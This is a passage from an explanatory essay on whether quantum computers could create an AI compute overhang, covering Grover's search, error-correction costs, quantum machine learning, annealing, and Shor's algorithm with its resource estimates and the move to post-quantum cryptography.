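Another reader imagined hundreds of nearly identical AI agents, each negotiating for a different group of people, with a "regulator" agent overseeing them. If the regulator could predict what share of the agents would choose the same action, it could override some of them before they exhausted a common resource. Moreno thought a quantum computer could make that prediction, but said a set of graphics processors could easily do it too, by running the agents in parallel and sampling their choices. Quantum hardware might make the estimate more precise for the same effort, probably by a quadratic factor, but he was unsure how useful that would be.

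In a follow-up report that took him about 80 hours, Sevilla weakly recommended against funding research or choosing a career where quantum computing and alignment meet. He was more interested in how a quantum compute overhang would affect AI timelines, but he thought that research would have to wait for a better understanding of how extra computing affects timelines. As evidence against a large effect, he noted that the human brain does not seem to use quantum speedups, which suggests that they are hard to exploit or not very useful for general intelligence.

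Later writing on quantum computing and AI has not produced the missing insight. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, leaves open whether principles from physics can help explain how to make AI systems safe.

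## Grover's algorithm and quantum machine learning: what quantum hardware would make practical

Sevilla and Moreno, in worrying about a quantum compute overhang, assumed that quantum computers would make practical some AI algorithms that are now too slow to use. Whether such algorithms exist depends on how many steps a quantum computer saves and how much longer each step takes than on a classical computer. Much of the computing in AI consists of searching through candidates, optimising, sampling from a probability distribution, or solving large systems of equations. Researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for all of these, and Grover's search algorithm has the widest range of uses.

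### How Grover's algorithm works

Suppose a problem has *N* possible answers, only one of which is right, and a computer can check any answer but has no information about which ones to try first. An ordinary computer has to check them one at a time, and finds the right one after *N*/2 checks on average. Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, compared this to looking for a name in a phone directory printed in random order, and showed that a quantum computer needs only about √*N* checks. Computer scientists call the checking procedure an oracle, because the search uses its results without examining how it works.

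The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put the qubits into an equal superposition of all *N* candidates, so that each has an amplitude of 1/√*N*.
2. Run the oracle once on the whole superposition. It reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average of them all, so that one lying below the average ends up the same distance above it.
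4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.785 × √*N* times, then measure.

With a million candidates, every amplitude starts at 0.001. The oracle changes the right answer's amplitude to −0.001, which barely affects the average. That amplitude is now 0.002 below the average, so the reflection raises it to 0.003. The next repetition raises it to about 0.005. After 100 repetitions a measurement would give the right answer about 4% of the time, and after 785 it would almost always do so. An ordinary search would take 500,000 checks on average. Physicists call this amplitude amplification and can apply it to any procedure that succeeds with a small probability.

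The number 0.785 is π/4, and Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* explains it geometrically. Each repetition rotates the state by an angle of about 2/√*N* towards the right answer. The starting state is almost at a right angle to that answer, so the rotation has to cover about π/2, which takes about π/4 × √*N* repetitions. Further repetitions rotate the state past the answer, and after 1,570 the chance of success is back near zero. Zalka calculated that stopping a little early, and starting again if the answer is wrong, reduces the average number of repetitions by about 12%.

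### Why no quantum algorithm searches faster

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved that any quantum search needs on the order of √*N* checks if it can learn about the candidates only through the oracle. They had the result by 1994, before Grover found his algorithm.

The proof starts by running an arbitrary search algorithm on a list that contains no right answer. Each time the algorithm consults the oracle, it divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates. After *T* consultations the shares add up to *T*, so at least one of the *N* candidates has received a total of at most *T*/*N*. If that candidate is then made the right answer, the final quantum state changes by a distance of at most 2*T*/√*N*. For a million candidates and ten consultations, that distance is at most 0.02, and no measurement can reliably tell the two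 states apart. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of √*N* consultations. Zalka later tightened the argument and showed that Grover's algorithm gives the best possible chance of success for any number of consultations up to about 0.785 × √*N*.

Nobody knows whether quantum computers can efficiently solve the large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* explains that no brute-force quantum method will. A faster algorithm would have to exploit some structure in the problem, as Shor's algorithm does for factoring. Structure often helps ordinary computers too.

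### The break-even time

A quantum computer performs each step far more slowly than an ordinary one, so Grover's algorithm is faster only on large enough problems. Let *Rc* be the number of candidates the ordinary computer checks per second, and *Rq* the number of Grover repetitions the quantum computer performs per second.

- Checking every candidate takes the ordinary computer *N*/*Rc* seconds.
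- The quantum search takes 0.785 × √*N*/*Rq* seconds.
- The two are equal when √*N* = 0.785 × *Rc*/*Rq*.

Putting this value of √*N* back into the quantum search time gives

break-even time = 0.617 × *Rc*/*Rq*²

because 0.785 squared is 0.617. For shorter jobs the ordinary computer finishes first. If it stops as soon as it finds the answer, it checks only half of the candidates on average, and the break-even time doubles.

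Suppose the ordinary computer checks 10^12 candidates a second and the quantum computer does 1,000 repetitions a second. They break even after about 617,000 seconds, or 7 days, on a problem with roughly 6 × 10^17 candidates. If the competitor is a cluster that checks 10^15 a second, the break-even time is about 20 years. (These rates are illustrative.)

The quantum rate matters more than the classical one because the formula squares it. A quantum computer ten times faster would break even a hundred times sooner. Adding more quantum computers helps less than making one faster. A thousand classical chips finish a search a thousand times sooner than one, but Zalka proved that *S* quantum computers searching together are only √*S* times faster than one. If the number of classical chips grew a thousandfold, restoring the break-even time would take a thousand quantum computers.

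The formula also implies that brute-force quantum search could solve few problems in AI. In a year, at 1,000 repetitions a second, Grover's algorithm can search about 2^70 candidates, which is every combination of 70 yes-or-no choices. Using it to train a tiny neural network with 200 adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, would take about 10^30 repetitions, or some 3 × 10^19 years. Its quadratic speedup over blind search is too small to compete with the methods developers already use, which train networks with billions of adjustable numbers by calculating which way to nudge each one.

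### Why error correction slows quantum computers down

The best current machines make about one error in every thousand operations on pairs of qubits. The seven-day search above needs about 600 million repetitions, each containing many operations, so it would fail almost immediately without error correction.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. Qubits can't be copied this way, so engineers spread one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measure whether groups of neighbouring qubits agree. These comparisons show where errors have occurred without revealing the value of the logical qubit. An ordinary computer then works out the correction.

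The standard design, the surface code, has a size called its distance, *d*, and uses about 2*d*² physical qubits for each logical one. Engineers often estimate its error rate with a formula that Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, also used:

logical error rate ≈ 0.03 × (physical error rate/0.01)^((*d*+1)/2)

At a physical error rate of one in a thousand, a code of distance 3 gives about 3 errors in 10,000 operations. A code of distance 25 uses about 1,250 physical qubits and gives about 3 errors in 10^15 operations. If the physical error rate is above one in a hundred, a bigger code increases the logical error rate.

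This reliability slows the machine down. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) calculated how long it takes to run one Toffoli gate, the quantum counterpart of a chip's elementary logic gates. One round of comparisons takes about a microsecond on a superconducting machine. A Toffoli gate uses up a special state that the machine must prepare separately, which takes about 5.5 × *d* rounds. With *d* = 30, that is about 170 microseconds, while a few transistors do the equivalent job in well under a nanosecond.

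More recent designs have not closed the gap. In *The Fast for the Curious*, McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025) expect error-corrected quantum computers to perform thousands to millions of logical operations a second, compared with billions of clock cycles a second for ordinary computers. This comparison understates the gap, because a single graphics chip can perform more than 10^13 arithmetic operations a second, each made up of many elementary ones.

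### Published estimates

Babbush and colleagues, who work at Google, generalised the break-even calculation to larger speedups. If an ordinary computer needs *M*^*d* steps where a quantum computer needs *M* (with *d* now standing for the size of the speedup), they break even at

*t*Q × (*t*Q/*t*C)^(1/(*d*−1))

where *t*Q and *t*C are the times the quantum and ordinary computers take for one step. For *d* = 2 this is the formula above without the 0.617. For a fourth-power speedup, the large ratio *t*Q/*t*C enters only as a cube root.

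Even their most generous example, a check that needs only 100 Toffoli gates, takes 17 milliseconds. At about 59 repetitions a second, the seven-day example would take more than five years. They also considered simulated annealing, an ordinary optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts bad ones less and less often. They assumed a quadratic speedup for the quantum version and took its resource estimates from earlier work.

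In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) estimated how complicated each check in a quantum search could be if the quantum computer had to beat a classical chip within about two weeks. They compared one chip the size of a 2020 graphics processor with a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. With a quadratic speedup, each check could contain at most 68 elementary logic operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication. A cubic speedup allowed about 46,000 multiplications, and a fourth-power speedup allowed 2.8 million. Evaluating a large neural network once takes billions of multiplications, so a quantum search that used such a network to score its candidates would fail this test even with a fourth-power speedup.

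Newer work supports the pessimism about quadratic speedups but gives some hope for larger ones. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews several studies that found quadratic speedups impractical and reaches the same conclusion about the hash guessing used in Bitcoin mining.

*Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a hopeful estimate for 8-SAT, a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. It combines amplitude amplification with a quantum optimisation method called QAOA, for a speedup of about the fourth power. The paper compares a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits to a classical computer with only 46 processor cores, limited to the power that error correction would use. It estimates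 that, with optimistic hardware improvements, about 9 million qubits could match a whole supercomputer in 3 hours.

Incudini and Mazzola studied sampling from the Ising model, in which many two-valued variables influence each other. Some older neural networks, called Boltzmann machines, learn by drawing samples of this type. The usual sampling method, a Markov chain, proposes a random change and then accepts or rejects it. Earlier quantum versions, called quantum walks, gave a quadratic speedup to chains whose proposals came from an ordinary computer. Incudini and Mazzola used the quantum computer to generate the proposals as well, and estimated a sixth-power speedup. They extrapolated this from simulations of systems with 3 to 10 variables, so it is much less certain than Grover's speedup. Under optimistic hardware assumptions, their method could handle about 90 variables within a year of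 running time.

| Estimate | Task | Speedup | Ordinary competitor | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Search, 100-gate check | Quadratic | One core | 2.4 hours |
| Babbush and colleagues | Search, 100-gate check | Quadratic | A million times faster | 280 years |
| Babbush and colleagues | Simulated annealing, 512 variables | Quadratic | One core | 320 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | Simulated annealing, 512 variables | Fourth power (hypothetical) | A million times faster | 4.9 hours |
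| Omanakuttan and colleagues | 8-SAT, 179 variables | About fourth power | 46 cores | 15 hours |
| Incudini and Mazzola | Ising sampling, older quantum walk | Quadratic | One specialised chip | About 1,000 years |
| Incudini and Mazzola | Ising sampling, new quantum walk | About sixth power | One specialised chip | Under a day |

The classical methods in such estimates can also improve. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, describes a quantum calculation on a model of magnetism that beat brute-force simulation. Researchers then reproduced the results on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

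### Where the machines stand in 2026

The physicist John Preskill estimated in his talk *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025) that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would need billions or trillions of operations on pairs of qubits, while current machines can run thousands. IBM's and Google's superconducting devices have over 100 qubits each. Machines that hold neutral atoms in beams of light have thousands of physical qubits, but make more errors and run more slowly. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives a similar range of 10^9 to 10^12 operations for uses such as chemistry and optimisation.

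In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), a round of error correction on an atom-based machine took 4.45 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the microsecond that Babbush and colleagues assumed. The team had not tried to run the machine quickly, and expected that each layer of logical operations could come down to about 4 milliseconds. They also expected that one such layer might replace several hundred rounds on a machine whose qubits cannot move, so the real disadvantage is smaller than the difference in round times.

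Grover's algorithm has run only on toy problems. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports a search on logical qubits over eight items, two of which were correct answers. A classical search that checks one item and then guesses succeeds 46% of the time. The team estimated that the quantum search would beat this if the error rates were slightly lower.

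### Quantum machine learning and the cost of data

Some researchers have claimed exponential speedups for machine learning, which would be much larger than a quadratic one. Most of these claims go back to HHL, an algorithm for linear equations that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. Many machine learning tasks, such as fitting a line through data, involve solving systems of linear equations. An ordinary computer's work grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, *N*. Under the right conditions, HHL's work grows only with the logarithm of *N*, which for a trillion unknowns is about 40.

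In 2015, Aaronson listed the conditions for a quantum speedup in solving linear equations. The computer must be able to load the known quantities into a quantum state quickly. It must also be able to apply the table of coefficients efficiently, which usually means that most of the coefficients are zero. Tiny changes in the data must not cause large changes in the solution. The last condition is that a summary of the solution is enough. The algorithm produces a quantum state whose amplitudes encode the solution, but a measurement returns only one position from it at random, so reading out all *N* values would take at least about *N* runs and remove the speedup.

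The loading condition is a particular problem for AI, which learns from huge collections of ordinary data. Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer can load one gigabit a second, 10,000 times less than an existing chip. It would take about four and a half hours to load a trillion 16-bit numbers, which the chip could load in less than two seconds. An algorithm that needs all of these numbers loses its exponential advantage in the loading step. Searching a phone directory with Grover's algorithm has the same problem, because reading in every name takes as long as an ordinary search. Quantum algorithms are better suited to problems with a short description and a long calculation.

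The estimated running times can be enormous even for problems that HHL seems to fit. McArdle and colleagues list a published estimate for calculating how strongly an object reflects radar, which reduces to solving linear equations. The calculation would take about 10^29 basic operations and 2.5 × 10^17 years. They note that later techniques could improve this substantially, but the gap to a practical running time is very large.

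### Tang's classical algorithm

One of the best-regarded claims of an exponential quantum speedup concerned recommendation systems, which predict what customers will like from what they and others have already chosen. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of customers and products. It seemed to avoid the loading problem by assuming that the shop already stored its data in a suitable structure, and it returned a recommendation for one customer instead of the whole table of preferences.

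Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, an undergraduate he was supervising, prove that no ordinary algorithm could do as well. In 2018 she found one that could. Her method works roughly like this:

1. Treat the preferences as a large table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. A few types of taste explain most of the table, so a much simpler table can approximate it.
2. Use the same data structure that the quantum algorithm requires. It lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely than small ones.
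3. Pick a sample of rows and columns whose size does not depend on how many customers and products there are.
4. Find the main patterns in this small sample.
5. Use the patterns to draw a recommended product for a particular customer, again by random sampling.

The quantum algorithm had looked exponentially faster because people compared it with ordinary algorithms that lacked the same access to the data. Tang's algorithm eliminated that exponential advantage, though its first version was far too slow to use in practice and the quantum algorithm may still have a sizeable polynomial advantage. Tang and others soon found similar algorithms for several other tasks, including solving some linear equations of the kind HHL solves.

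*The vast world of quantum advantage* uses recommendation systems as its example in discussing whether a quantum advantage is predictable, meaning there is enough evidence to expect it to hold up once the hardware exists. The evidence is stronger for factoring, because mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a fast method for ordinary computers.

Tang's result also shows that quantum research can produce new insights about ordinary computing, a possibility Sevilla and Moreno leave out when they treat quantum computers as black-box accelerators. But like the quantum proofs of ordinary theorems, the result needed no quantum computer and started from a precisely stated problem. It therefore gives little reason to expect that quantum research will supply the missing formalisation of alignment.

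### Quantum neural networks

Another approach imitates neural networks more directly. A quantum computer runs a circuit with adjustable settings, and an ordinary computer measures how well it did, changes the settings a little, and has it run again. Researchers hoped that short circuits of this kind would be useful on noisy machines without error correction.

Training follows a slope, so a small change in a setting has to make a measurable difference to the result. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that for randomly chosen circuits the typical slope shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Researchers call the resulting nearly flat landscape a barren plateau. If the slope's variance halves with each extra qubit, a circuit with 50 qubits has a typical slope of about 3 × 10^−8. Detecting it takes around 10^15 runs, or more than 30 years for one setting at a million runs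 a second.

Some designs provably avoid barren plateaus. Marco Cerezo and colleagues found in 2023 that the features that prevent the plateau usually confine the calculation to a small part of the space of possible states. An ordinary computer can then often simulate the circuit, sometimes after a quantum computer has made some initial measurements. They did not claim this for every design, and a clever choice of starting settings may still help. But designers have no general method for finding circuits that are both trainable and hard to simulate.

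Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about twenty quantum algorithms for AI and found none that replaced the whole training cycle. Modern training makes a long series of small adjustments, each depending on the one before. Gabor and colleagues thought replacing this cycle with a single quantum calculation might be the largest gain quantum computing could offer AI, if it is possible at all, but they doubted whether a quantum computer could ever handle enough training data to do it.

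### The best positive results

*Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) makes the optimistic case. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has an interest in the outcome, but some of the results the paper cites are substantial.

The clearest quantum advantage in machine learning is for data that is itself quantum. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at Google, Caltech and elsewhere showed that a quantum computer that processes quantum states directly can learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer examples than a learner that measures each state separately. This advantage is proven, and no ordinary algorithm can remove it, because separate measurements do not collect enough information. It could matter for sensors that pass quantum states straight to a quantum computer. The result does not apply to the text, images and computer code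 that language models learn from, because these are not quantum states.

Spiropulu and Neven also expect quantum computers to produce training data for ordinary AI. A quantum computer can simulate molecules and materials that ordinary computers can't, and a neural network could learn to predict chemical behaviour from the results. Quantum computers have their largest advantage in this kind of simulation. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that for one common type of physics problem they become faster than ordinary computers beyond a few tens of particles or sites. Preskill raised the possibility that AI running on ordinary computers will instead get good enough at these simulations to remove much of the demand for quantum computers, although it currently has too little data on the hardest materials.

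For optimisation, Spiropulu and Neven point to Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a recent algorithm that converts certain optimisation problems into the task of correcting errors in a message. For some problems with a special algebraic structure, it needs exponentially fewer steps than the best known methods for ordinary computers. It is not known whether problems that arise in AI have the right structure.

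The suggestion that a quantum AI might one day beat an ordinary one at chess or Go is more speculative. The general-purpose speedup would be quadratic, and ordinary chess programs already get a similar speedup from alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. A strong program also evaluates positions with a neural network, so each quantum check would take a lot of computation.

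### Quantum annealing

One critic of the 2019 paper thought quantum annealing would be the important application for AI, and that researchers should ask what machine learning would look like with a large speedup on optimisation problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits. Sevilla and Moreno replied that annealing is closely related to quantum walks and Grover's algorithm, so they would be surprised if it behaved very differently.

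A quantum annealer represents a problem as a set of interacting qubits whose energy is lowest when they hold the best answer. It starts with the qubits in a simple lowest-energy state and gradually changes the interactions into those of the real problem. If the change is slow enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state and end up holding the best answer. The smaller the gap between the lowest energy and the next one, the slower the change has to be. For hard problems this gap can become exponentially small, and the required time exponentially long.

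There are two strong arguments for annealing. The company D-Wave already sells annealers with thousands of qubits, which run without the full error correction that Grover's algorithm needs. Machine learning also involves a lot of optimisation and sampling where a good answer is enough, so a machine that sometimes misses the best answer could still be useful.

Tests of D-Wave's quantum machines have had mixed results. In 2014 Troels Rønnow and colleagues tested one with about 500 qubits on random problems and found no evidence of a quantum speedup. In 2016 Google researchers reported that a newer machine was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. But they had designed the problems to suit the quantum machine, and other classical algorithms did much better than simulated annealing.

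The strongest optimisation result so far came in 2025 from Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar. They used a simple form of error suppression to get over 1,300 qubits with fewer errors from a D-Wave quantum annealer. The time it took to find answers within about 1% of the best possible grew more slowly with problem size than the time taken by a leading method on ordinary computers. The test covered one family of artificial problems, arranged to fit the machine's wiring, and did not show an advantage in finding the exact best answer. Also in 2025, D-Wave researchers claimed to have simulated a magnetic material beyond the reach of ordinary supercomputers, but other groups soon disputed part of the claim with improved simulations on ordinary computers.

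These results make annealing more promising than the critic's opponents might have expected, but they do not show the large general speedup the critic imagined. Most problems also have more connections between variables than the machine has between qubits, so each variable has to occupy several qubits. A machine with thousands of qubits may therefore handle only a few hundred variables.

### Which speedups would create an overhang

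A compute overhang for AI requires a large speedup that arrives quickly and applies to something AI developers want to compute. Quadratic speedups fall short because a quantum computer would have to run for years or centuries to break even with many classical chips, and the number of those chips keeps growing. Grover's algorithm is therefore a poor candidate for the overhang that Sevilla and Moreno worried about, even though it best fits their description of a brute-force method.

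The exponential speedups in simulating quantum systems and in factoring are large enough to be practical on a sufficiently big quantum computer, which could suddenly make chemists and code-breakers more capable. AI would gain indirectly, through better training data for science, and only as fast as people could generate the data and train on it. Most claims of exponential speedups for machine learning on ordinary data fail because loading the data or reading out the results takes too long, or because better classical algorithms remove the advantage.

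Speedups of the fourth power or more lie in between. If the estimates for logic puzzles and Ising sampling hold up, a machine with millions of qubits could quickly solve some small, hard problems that no ordinary computer can. An AI system could use such a machine for planning or scheduling, as it uses other software. This would be a real but narrow overhang. It would not speed up the training of large neural networks, the computation that matters most to today's AI developers.

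The main uncertainty is whether someone will find a better algorithm. Incudini and Mazzola cut an estimated break-even time from 1,000 years to less than a day, on the same assumed hardware, by questioning an assumption about where the proposals in a quantum walk had to come from. A similar idea for training neural networks would change the conclusion. But the hardware would still need to grow from thousands of operations to billions, so if the idea were published soon, AI safety researchers would probably have years to study it before anyone could run it at scale.

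## Shor's algorithm: a known danger that waits for hardware

Shor's algorithm is the clearest case of a harmful algorithm that people have written down in full but cannot yet run. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, which would break the encryption that keeps much internet traffic secret. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents helped write the attack on two standard kinds of key in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Attackers still lack a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run it.

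### From factoring to finding a period

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a different problem, finding how often a sequence of numbers repeats. Suppose the number to factor is 15:

1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Multiply 7 by itself again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on. They repeat every four steps, so the period is 4.
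3. Since 7^4 leaves a remainder of 1, 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50.
4. 15 divides 48 × 50 but neither 48 nor 50 alone, so each of them contains one of its factors. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and for 50 and 15 it is 5.

Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 14 have period 2, but 14 + 1 is 15 itself, so step 4 only gives back 15. An odd period fails too, because it can't be halved. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through both outcomes for 77. The starting number 15 fails because its period is 5, while 18 has period 30 and leads to the factors 7 and 11. For a product of two odd primes, a randomly chosen starting number works at least half the time.

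An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, which can have hundreds of digits when the number being factored does. The quantum computer does only this step. For 15, Shor's original method uses eight qubits to hold an equal superposition of every exponent from 0 to 255, and calculates the remainder for all of them at once. Measuring at this point would give one random exponent and its remainder, so the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes amplitudes cancel everywhere except at multiples of 64, which is 256 divided by the period, 4.

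The measurement therefore gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, each a quarter of the time. Dividing 64 or 192 by 256 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator, 4, is the period. The other two results don't reveal the period, so the operator has to run the machine again. A wrong answer is easy to recognise because 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 7^2 leaves a remainder of 4, not 1.

### Which codes fail

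RSA, one of the most common forms of encryption, uses a public key that contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. In RSA-2048, the usual size, the product is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits. Anyone who factors the product can work out the private key.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Computing the public key from the private key is quick, but the best known classical method for doing the reverse takes exponential time. Shor's algorithm can also recover the private key, because the key can be calculated from the period of a similar function.

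*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web traffic, encrypted messaging, software updates, passports and most cryptocurrencies among the things that depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. Engineers like elliptic-curve keys because they are almost ten times shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. But their shortness also makes them more vulnerable to quantum computers, because a smaller machine can break them.

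### How the estimated machine shrank

In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits and 1.1 days. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it again, to fewer than a million qubits running for under a week. Gidney kept the 2019 hardware assumptions, including one error in every thousand operations and a microsecond for each round of error correction, so the reduction came from better methods.

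Three methods account for most of the reduction in qubits. One came from Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, who found a way to avoid storing a full 2,048-bit result. Their calculation works with remainders modulo thousands of small primes and keeps only a few bits of the answer. It cut the number of logical qubits to about 1,400, from more than 6,000 in the 2019 design, but needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced the gate count to 6.5 billion.

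He also stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, so this alone saves more than a million physical ones. Third, he used a method that takes fewer resources to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use up.

Some of this gain came from running a smaller machine for longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a much smaller saving in total work than the earlier fall from 1,100 million in 2012. The smaller size still matters, because building a large enough machine is the main obstacle and an attacker can usually wait a week.

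Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about hardware. The 2026 estimates that go that low change those assumptions. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assumed a machine that moves atoms with lasers. Distant qubits can then interact directly, which allows codes that store one logical qubit in only three or four physical ones. Pappalardo and colleagues assumed superconducting "cat" qubits, which very rarely flip between 0 and 1 by accident, so most of the error correction can go towards the other kind of error.

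| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues (2012) | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | Flat grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid |
| Cain and colleagues (2026) | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
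| Babbush and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Flat grid |
| Cain and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes | Cat qubits |

The smallest estimates are the least secure. The cat-qubit estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years between accidental flips, but the longest time reported by Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With an hour between flips, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that about 45,000 qubits would be needed. Most of that team works for Alice & Bob, and several of Cain's co-authors work for Oratomic, a company working on atom-based quantum computers. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in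 one array but have computed with only about 500.

Even so, the trend makes it hard to forecast the date of a working attack from hardware alone. If we assume that the number of good qubits doubles every two years, a twentyfold cut in the number required would bring the attack forward by almost nine years. In terms of the hardware and software curve, better ideas are reducing the amount of hardware needed while the amount available grows.

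This has made some researchers more careful about what they publish. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing why. It shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that gave correct results on 9,000 random test inputs. Secrecy may not have gained much time, because by October Pappalardo and colleagues had openly described a design with 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million Toffoli gates, compared with the 1,450 and 70 million that Babbush and colleagues reported.

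### Replacing the codes

Post-quantum cryptography, the defence against Shor's algorithm, runs on ordinary computers and is based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, even with a quantum computer. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which prove who issued a message or a software update. ML-KEM relies on a version of learning with errors, the problem that Mahadev's protocol for checking quantum computers also relies on.

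Encryption that uses a secret key both sides already share can mostly stay as it is. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's search, would take about 460 million years to find a 128-bit key at 1,000 repetitions a second.

The most urgent problem is that an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once a code-breaking quantum computer exists. Suppose an attacker copies an encrypted medical file in 2026 that should stay private for 25 years, and such a computer arrives in 2035. The attacker could read the file for the last 16 of those years, and switching to better encryption in 2030 would not protect the copy. Digital signatures are less exposed, because a forger has to produce the forgery while people still trust the old key.

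The US government's deadlines follow the same order. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the most sensitive federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signing by the end of 2031. NIST's final plan, released in October 2026, lets other users keep the old methods at their own risk after 2030, but NIST's standards will forbid those methods after 2035. Gidney supports those dates. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he does not want security to depend on slow progress.

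MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. Counting from August 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 goal leaves little room for delay. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* notes that Google and some others think a code-breaking machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. US government auditors found in October 2026 that federal agencies had not prepared adequately, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Britain's national cyber security agency, the NCSC, wants organisations to finish their most important changes by the start of 2031.

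Old-style Bitcoin addresses whose public keys are visible hold more than 1.7 million bitcoins. Where the owners have lost their private keys, nobody can transfer the coins to a safer scheme.

### What it means for a code to be secure

Cryptographers could begin this work decades before the machine because they already had a precise statement of what they wanted. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption mathematically. A common version of the definition is a game:

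1. An attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. The defender tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing. An attacker who could learn anything about a message, such as whether it begins with "yes", could beat guessing by choosing two messages that differ in that respect. So the definition rules out all partial leaks without listing them.

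After Shor's discovery, cryptographers could keep their definitions of security and only had to assume that the attacker might have a quantum computer. RSA is not secure against such an attacker. For some other schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem such as learning with errors, which is believed to be hard even for quantum computers.

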